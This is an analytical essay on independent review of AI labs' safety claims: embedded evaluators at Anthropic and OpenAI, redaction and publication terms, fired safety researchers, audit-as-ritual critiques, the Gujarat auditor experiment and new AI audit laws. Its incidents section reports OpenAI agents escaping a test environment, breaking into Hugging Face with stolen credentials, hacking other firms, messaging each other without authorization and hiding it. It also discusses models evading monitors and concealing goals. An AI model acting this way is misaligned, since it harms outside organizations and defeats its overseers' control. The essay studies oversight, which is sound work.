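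METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

This is fairly close to a backtest of a reviewer, but METR made both the objection and the later estimate, so it had some reason to find itself right. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, they changed their minds because of the data. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

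### Evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from the November report. According to METR, the company removed most of the evidence that was most useful for METR's conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal. It also said researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

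METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles, so other researchers can't check whether METR overlooked one.

METR could at least describe the gaps. A German translation of its summary, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions a table of important evidence that METR could or could not discuss. It also says METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

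Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

His second reason is a good one, since it concerns public safety as well as profit. But the company decided how much secrecy safety required, and it also benefits commercially from that secrecy. In its sabotage reviews, METR found the redactions to Anthropic's reports reasonable on balance, but those redactions were small. When a company removes most of the key evidence, it could show that evidence to a second reviewer under the same confidentiality terms. The second reviewer could then publish whether she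 agreed with the first, without giving competitors the details.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On October 15, while METR was still working on that assessment, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement for embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

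Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what Anthropic removed. This is a clear improvement on METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, when Anthropic could block publication. Even then, METR could tell the public that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if Anthropic had blocked its publication.

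Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside reviewers. Reviewers at the first level investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those at the second see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third level adds access close to an employee's, and METR is the only reviewer at that level so far. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Most reviewers may therefore not get the same terms as METR.

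Anthropic compared METR's employee-level access to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is reasonable for access, because a reviewer who works in the building can notice a problem before anyone writes a report about it and can ask questions she would not have thought of from the documents alone. Unlike bank examiners, who normally keep their findings confidential, METR can publish.

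The comparison with bank examination is weaker for independence and influence. A bank can't choose who examines it, and its regulator can order it to change its practices. Anthropic chose METR, and none of the reported terms would let METR delay a release. METR's position is closer to that of a railway assessment body, though railway rules require a company to explain in writing why it rejects a finding, and the reported terms don't require this of Anthropic.

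### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI tried a small version of embedded evaluation first. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports.

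OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its deployed safeguards, but they had not verified this, just as nobody at JPMorgan had checked the promised fix to the London Whale spreadsheets.

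On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced its first agreements on November 16 with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their work:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
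- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after the main training.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some of its findings.

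Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. A reviewer can refute the third claim by finding one case in the company's records. Such specific claims are much easier to check than a claim that no catastrophe will happen, but the narrow scope makes a reviewer less likely to find a danger that nobody has listed.

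OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Information from employees has an extra restriction, which protects OpenAI from rumors. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

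The terms have changed a lot in less than a year, and not always in the reviewers' favor:

| Review | Could the company block publication? | What could it redact? | Could reviewers discuss redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Yes | Sensitive information | Could say they happened |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | They could publish only a summary | Sensitive information | No |
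| METR on Anthropic's acceleration, November | Not the overall conclusions about risk | Any nonpublic information | Yes, without the details |
| METR inside Anthropic, announced in October | No | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, and could dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | No such right reported | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, including their effect |

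Critics of the OpenAI agreements focused on reviewers' contact with staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's reviewers, the reviewers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx also objects that no reviewer can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

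OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that reviewers can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that reviewers have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally.

Von Arx's objection is serious because a reviewer who can speak only to approved employees, with the company's knowledge, is less likely to hear about unfavorable results that the company has not disclosed. Boeing, for example, did not tell its regulator about an unfavorable simulator result for the 737 MAX. Asking to speak to someone else helps only if the reviewer already suspects that the person knows something relevant.

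Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organizations but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the new agreements as supporting its commitments under a White House accord it signed in September. It is unclear whether any of the four organizations has published findings from them yet.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

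Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organizations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three dismissed researchers said that communications about the dismissals had discouraged former colleagues from speaking openly.

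OpenAI gave a different account in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes in full. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more specific reasons.

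Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had a good reason that it can't publish or used a pretext, as the researchers claim. In either case, employees who have heard both accounts know that contact with outside reviewers can be dangerous but not which kind of contact to avoid, so the safest response for them is to tell reviewers less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing rules on what employees may tell embedded evaluators, even if it never explains the dismissals.

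Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later, so it did not pull back, or at least not completely.

### Payment, dependence and staffing

Donations fund METR, and it does not accept payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious incentive to please a client. But METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and credits (tokens) for running them.

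METR still can't do this work unless the companies invite it, so it might soften its criticism without noticing. Its record is mildly reassuring. In May it found that Anthropic had not supported a conclusion, and in November it found that the company's public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic gave it better access between the two. But METR ultimately agreed with the company in both sabotage reviews, and readers can't tell how much its wish for future access affected its judgment, if at all.

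Goodfire's position is more awkward because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a reviewer that might later sell itself to the company it reviews still has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

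The companies also choose their reviewers, and experts told Reuters that this was a concern. A company could keep inviting people who are honest and competent but tend to agree with it. The companies behind the EPR could not select their nuclear regulators this way.

Even a reviewer with perfect incentives is limited by its staffing. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thinks the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and their regulators have decades of experience. He also warns that METR's staff could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

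Six people can find a lot, though Krell is right that they can't check everything. Apollo's six people will put in up to 24 person-months at OpenAI, about six times the effort behind the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. In the METR and Redwood pilot, two people found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. Since they found so many so quickly, they probably missed others. A small team should therefore report which areas it had no time to examine, so that readers don't take its silence about them as approval.

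### What the 2026 incidents contradicted

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press. KJZZ reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked other companies over the summer, communicated with each other without authorization and tried to hide what they had done. In a lawsuit, California has alleged 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI.

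These incidents caused harm but no catastrophe, so they are a partial check on what companies and reviewers had assumed. They involved OpenAI's models and safeguards, so they do not directly test METR's conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.6, but they are relevant to some of the assumptions behind those conclusions.

One assumption was that a lack of known incidents is reassuring, and METR had relied on it to some extent in its review of the Opus 4.6 report. After the break-in, OpenAI spent months reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the affected organizations, so harmful actions had taken place before the company knew their full extent. METR had already recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, so that a report of no incidents would be more convincing. This was good advice, and METR should perhaps have given less weight to a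 few weeks without known incidents.

The incidents also weakened the assumption that ordinary misbehavior is a minor problem. Three of the four main claims in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 were about misaligned goals, and METR treated cheating on tasks mostly as weak evidence of such goals. OpenAI's agents apparently broke into another company to get help with a task. They needed only a willingness to ignore limits that got in the way, not a lasting plan against their developers. A reviewer should therefore treat cheating as a danger in itself, at least when the model can hack.

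Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would struggle to spread its goals to other copies, because the copies could communicate only in plain text that employees or software monitor. METR made the minor objection that a message able to corrupt the copies might also corrupt an AI monitor. Agents at OpenAI communicated without authorization while taking part in harmful actions. This doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, because OpenAI's safeguards may have been worse, but Anthropic now needs to show that its own monitoring would have caught the messages.

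Some reviewers had anticipated the danger. In May 2026, METR published a study of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", in which they operate without permission for their own ends. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had also described a model that escapes from a badly isolated test with stolen passwords. Neither warning predicted the break-in exactly, but both were closer to what happened than a general assurance that current models were too limited to cause serious trouble. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed anything in response before July.

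The incidents don't show whether any model has stable, dangerous goals, or how likely a break-in is to lead to something much worse, and these are the questions that matter most for a catastrophe. They also can't settle METR's doubt about whether Opus 4.6 could hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. The record includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so a model that hid its goals well enough would not appear in it.

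## The objection that validation is a ritual

Anthropic and OpenAI can both now say that outsiders have reviewed their safety work. Some social scientists would object that organizations value such reviews mainly for the comfort they give, and that this comfort doesn't depend on whether the reviewers find anything. The objection comes from studies of schools, accountants and factories, but it may apply even better to AI.

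### The audit society

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known version of this objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had once been mostly a check on companies' accounts, but it had spread to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Power attributed this spread to political demands for accountability, which he thought audits could not fully meet.

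Suppose a government wants to know whether a hospital treats its patients safely. An auditor can't watch every operation, so she checks the hospital's system of control, an approach Power called the control of control. She asks whether the hospital has a policy on medical errors, whether staff record them, and whether a manager reads the records.

The hospital then changes to suit the audit. It hires people to keep records, sets targets that an auditor can count, and documents every task. In some organizations the paperwork stays separate from the real work, and in others it crowds that work out.

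The auditor reports that the system is sound, and patients, managers and ministers are reassured. But nobody knows whether they should be, because they relied on the audit instead of measuring safety. If a scandal follows, people tend to blame that particular auditor and demand more audits.

An AI company could go through the same steps. Nobody can check directly that a model will never cause a catastrophe, so a reviewer checks that the company has a risk framework, that staff ran the tests it calls for, and that a senior person signed the results. The company learns which documents reviewers ask for and has them ready next time.

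Power's argument is stronger where outcome data are missing. Some bad financial audits are eventually exposed, because a company with false accounts may run out of money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was earning millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron when it overlooked signs of fraud there. Enron's collapse exposed the bad audits. An empty review of an AI safety case could keep reassuring people for as long as no catastrophe happened.

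A ritual review can do harm if people believe in it. In terms of the detector formula, a review is a ritual if its detection rate is no higher than its false-alarm rate, so a clean result does not make a serious flaw less likely. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw is 30 percent before and after the review, a flawed safety case means a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, and the company has an extra safeguard that halves the risk. With the safeguard, the risk is 1.5 in 10,000. If a clean review persuades the company to drop the safeguard, the risk rises to 3 in 10,000, twice what it would have been without the review.

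If nobody can measure what an audit contributes, Power can't show that it contributes little. He gives good reason to ignore how reassuring an audit feels, but someone still has to find out whether a particular kind of review works.

### Ceremony and safety work

Twenty years before Power's book, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why organizations adopt procedures that may do little good. They argued that an organization has to look legitimate to the people who fund and regulate it, and can do so by adopting the rules and offices those people expect. It then keeps these only loosely connected to the daily work so that they don't interfere with it. A school, for example, may check its teachers' certificates carefully but rarely observe lessons. The people involved need not be cynical, since most assume in good faith that everyone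 else is doing their job.

According to this objection, an AI company hires an outside reviewer because investors and governments expect it to. The reviewer may do excellent work, but the company gets much of the benefit as soon as it announces the review.

Drew Rae and David Provan apply a similar idea to workplaces in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019). Safety work is what people do in the name of safety, such as risk assessments, training and audits. The safety of work is whether the job hurts anyone. Rae and Provan argue that organizations often don't know whether their safety work makes the job safer, and that they continue much of it because it reassures managers, customers and regulators. A building firm could at least compare injuries on sites that do and don't use a particular form. An AI company can't do this with catastrophes, so outsiders have to judge it largely by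 its safety work.

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose advice shaped the review of Google DeepMind's safety case, is critical of safety cases in general. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop when they have enough, as happened with the Nimrod. Her criticism supports adversarial review, as long as the reviewers really try to find flaws. But a company could make adversarial review a ritual too, by scheduling a short one before each release and releasing the system whatever the reviewers find.

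### What safety audits lead people to fix

In *Audit Masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae looked for evidence of ritual in the corrective actions that followed safety audits. These actions mostly dealt with documents and management systems, and seldom with serious hazards. Summarizing the study in the New Zealand safety magazine *Safeguard*, Bateman writes that audits did not detect the weak signals that warn of disaster, and so served more to comfort people than to find serious problems. For example, an auditor at a warehouse might report an unsigned forklift inspection form but not the blind corner that forklifts share with pedestrians.

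Practitioners have similar worries. In *Safety Audits Differently*, Hummerdal reports being told that audits can lead staff to make their work look acceptable instead of improving it, and that incidents happen even on projects with good audit results. Le Coze and Dupré argue in *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?* that safety assessment methods need revising to reflect what researchers now know about the complexity of technological disasters.

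This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. A study of corrective actions counts the problems auditors raised, not the ones they missed, and an audit of a site with no serious hazards would also produce a list of missing signatures. To tell whether auditors missed serious hazards or there were none to find, somebody would have to know which hazards were there, either by inspecting the site more thoroughly or by planting some.

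A reader can easily make the same count for AI by tallying how many of a review's recommendations would change the model or its safeguards and how many would change only the document. METR made both kinds of recommendation in its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, but most of the known changes were to the reports.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how an empty audit can become a real one comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, some of the factories most likely to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator.

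On paper the system had good safeguards. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator recertified the teams every two years and could remove anyone who filed a false report. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take and analyze the samples. Some auditors were probably making up readings. The regulator believed the reports were useless for enforcement and did little more than a formal review of them.

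Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
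- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

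Toward the end, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. There, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, probably because readings far below it would have attracted more attention from the regulator. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, which brings the rate down to about 6 percent.

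Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully at plants with the new one. These auditors could therefore measure pollution correctly but had little reason to do so under the old system.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the improvement at the dirtiest plants. The regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

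The experiment tested all four changes together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed, though Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business even with back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking the samples. They also warn that the result may not apply to other sectors.

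For AI, Koivula and Tlaie propose something similar to the first two changes. Companies would pay into a common fund, for example 0.05 percent of what they invest in general-purpose AI. In 2025 that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. The fund would choose, pay and rotate the assessors. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but rotation did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat. The fund would still need a way to check whether its assessors' reports were accurate.

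### Back-checks for AI

The back-checks in Gujarat were possible because pollution has a true value, which an engineer could measure again about ten days later. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can check an estimate of it in the same way.

But a safety case also contains many smaller claims that a second reviewer can check, such as how often a filter stops dangerous requests or whether a cited source supports a statement. Suppose the first reviewer has approved 50 such claims and five of them are wrong. A second reviewer who checks ten at random has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. If only one claim is wrong, the chance of finding it is 20 percent. Those odds would be enough to worry a careless reviewer, particularly if her next contract depended on the result.

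Planted flaws can replace back-checks where no one can measure the truth. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2012 theoretical paper by Rahman, who proposed that whoever employs a monitor should sometimes change the thing being monitored and see whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need to do this because factory pollution varies anyway. For AI, an outsider could put an error into a copy of a safety case and see whether the reviewer objects.

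Later incidents can also test a reviewer's judgment, though more slowly. If she accepted a company's claim that its monitoring would catch unauthorized messages between agents, the company's logs may later show that the monitoring missed some.

None of these fully replaces a pollution meter. Gujarat's auditors could have measured pollution accurately, so better incentives were enough to improve their reports. But a reviewer of an AI system may work carefully and still be wrong, and a back-check will confirm the mistake if the second reviewer has the same blind spot.

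### What the new rules ask for

Critics of AI auditing call this ritual audit-washing. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu used the term in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), by analogy with greenwashing, for audits so weak or vaguely defined that they make a harmful system look acceptable. A reader of such an audit learns that it took place but not what the auditor was looking for. The new AI rules differ on whether anyone must look for flaws in a company's safety argument or only confirm that the company followed a documented procedure.

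Illinois has the strictest audit requirement in the United States. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audit in Senate Bill 315 has no counterpart in the frontier AI laws of California or New York. From January 1, 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

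Much of the law requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company whose framework calls for uninformative tests, as long as the company ran them. This is a very clear example of what Power calls the control of control. A pre-enactment version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not state that the auditor must test a model.

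However, that text forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor has to check compliance with this prohibition. A determined auditor could therefore ask whether the company's safety case misleads its readers. The company would have a defense if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the Gujarat plants did, but is not allowed to make the fee depend on the result. It then publishes a redacted copy of the report and sends that copy to the state. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, so officials may know no more than the public. The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies of this size.

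Illinois legislators heard part of the objection that validation is a ritual before they passed the bill. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, objected that nothing would stop his next-door neighbor from becoming an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could conduct the audits. Ninia Linero, of the industry group TechNet, still objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. She is right that auditors have little to guide them, though detailed standards would also give companies a checklist to satisfy.

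California chose a voluntary system. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors, and CIO Dive does not describe either as requiring companies to hire one. Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of auditors.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. When the agency designates an organization, it must consider whether that organization can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, but the text doesn't require anyone to use that ability. The organizations' annual reports must cover their methods and funding but not their findings.

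According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing over harm from the model proved otherwise. That would have rewarded companies for finding the most lenient certifier. In the final version, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is much better, although a company can still show a jury its clean audit.

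AB 1405 is mainly about conflicts of interest. A June version, summarized by CalMatters, would bar auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it, and would let the state remove violators from the registry. Such rules can catch an auditor who has a reason to be lenient, but not one who is independent and careless. SB 813 requires the agency to consider an organization's competence when deciding whether to suspend it, so missing an obvious flaw could count against the organization if someone discovered the mistake.

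The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a search for flaws. Koivula and Tlaie note that it sets out when companies need an independent assessment. Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for companies that look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The evaluators must examine the model as well as the paperwork. But each company chooses its own evaluators, and good tests do not guarantee that anyone will challenge the argument the company bases on the results.

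The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is the weakest of these arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. All three are formal structures of the kind Meyer and Rowan described, and it is unclear what the auditor has to look for.

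The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI, which supports an executive order of June 2, but has kept the framework confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it. Until he does, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers look for flaws in a company's safety case or just collect documents.

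### The defenders' reply

In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) writes that auditing is "not inherently value-subverting" and may even add value, even if he once thought it mostly harmful. He still argues that keeping an audit trail shapes how people in an organization think, so that they go on producing records for auditors and the system keeps growing.

Defenders can point out that routine checks of procedure catch some serious failures. JPMorgan's model reviewers asked for an error-prone spreadsheet process to be automated, but it wasn't, and nobody checked. An auditor who knew nothing about finance could have discovered this by going through a list of promised changes. The Illinois audit could likewise catch a developer that skips the tests in its own framework.

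Records also help people who read them later. The Nimrod inquiry could establish how many hazards were still open because the manufacturer had written them down. The problem was that the reviewers read so little, not that the list existed.

Gujarat shows that an audit that has become a ritual can stop being one. The form of the audit hardly changed. Auditors took the same measurements and sent the same kind of report to the same regulator, but the reports became much more truthful and the air and water became cleaner. The sceptics described the old system accurately, but it had become a ritual because of its incentives, which could be changed.

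This reply works best for claims that somebody can check. For the top-level claim that no catastrophe will happen, defenders of validation have no evidence like the Gujarat study, and Power's description still fits.

### Signs of a real challenge

To judge whether a review is a ritual, an outsider can look for signs that a ritual would be unlikely to produce. Any of these signs can be faked, but some are harder to fake than others.

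Finding planted flaws is the most direct sign that a review is more than a ritual, because a reviewer who isn't trying won't find them. A company can spoil the test by planting easy flaws, hinting at where they are, or running several tests and publishing only the best result. To prevent this, an outsider would have to choose the flaws, keep the list secret and publish every result.

Published criticism is easier to see. Suppose 30 percent of safety cases have a serious flaw, and a reviewer objects to 60 percent of the flawed cases and 20 percent of the rest. She should then object to 32 percent of the cases she reads, and the chance that she would approve ten in a row is about 2 percent. Ten straight approvals therefore suggest either that the cases are unusually good or that she isn't really looking. But once people start counting objections, reviewers will add trivial ones. A company may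 welcome a dozen minor criticisms, since they make the approval look hard-won. A better sign of real scrutiny is an objection to a claim that the company's conclusion depends on, in words the company would not have chosen.

Changed decisions are harder to fake, because delaying a release or restricting a model costs money. Bank supervisors were right to ask for cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model. Still, a company that expects to make a concession can ask for more than it wants. If it plans to release a model to 1,000 customers, it can propose 10,000 and then agree to 1,000 when its reviewers object. To rule this out, the company would have to record its plan before the review begins. Revisions to the wording of a risk report are easy to make and should count for much less.

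The rarest sign that validation is more than a ritual is probably a reviewer losing work because she missed something. For years, Gujarat's regulator had the power to strike off dishonest auditors, but the threat meant little while nobody repeated their measurements. A company could also use a missed flaw as an excuse to drop its toughest reviewer. And reviewers who fear for their contracts may object to everything to protect themselves, which would raise both their detection rate and their false-alarm rate and make their objections less informative. Whoever decides whether to replace a reviewer therefore needs a record of both her misses and her false alarms, and should not be the company she reviewed.
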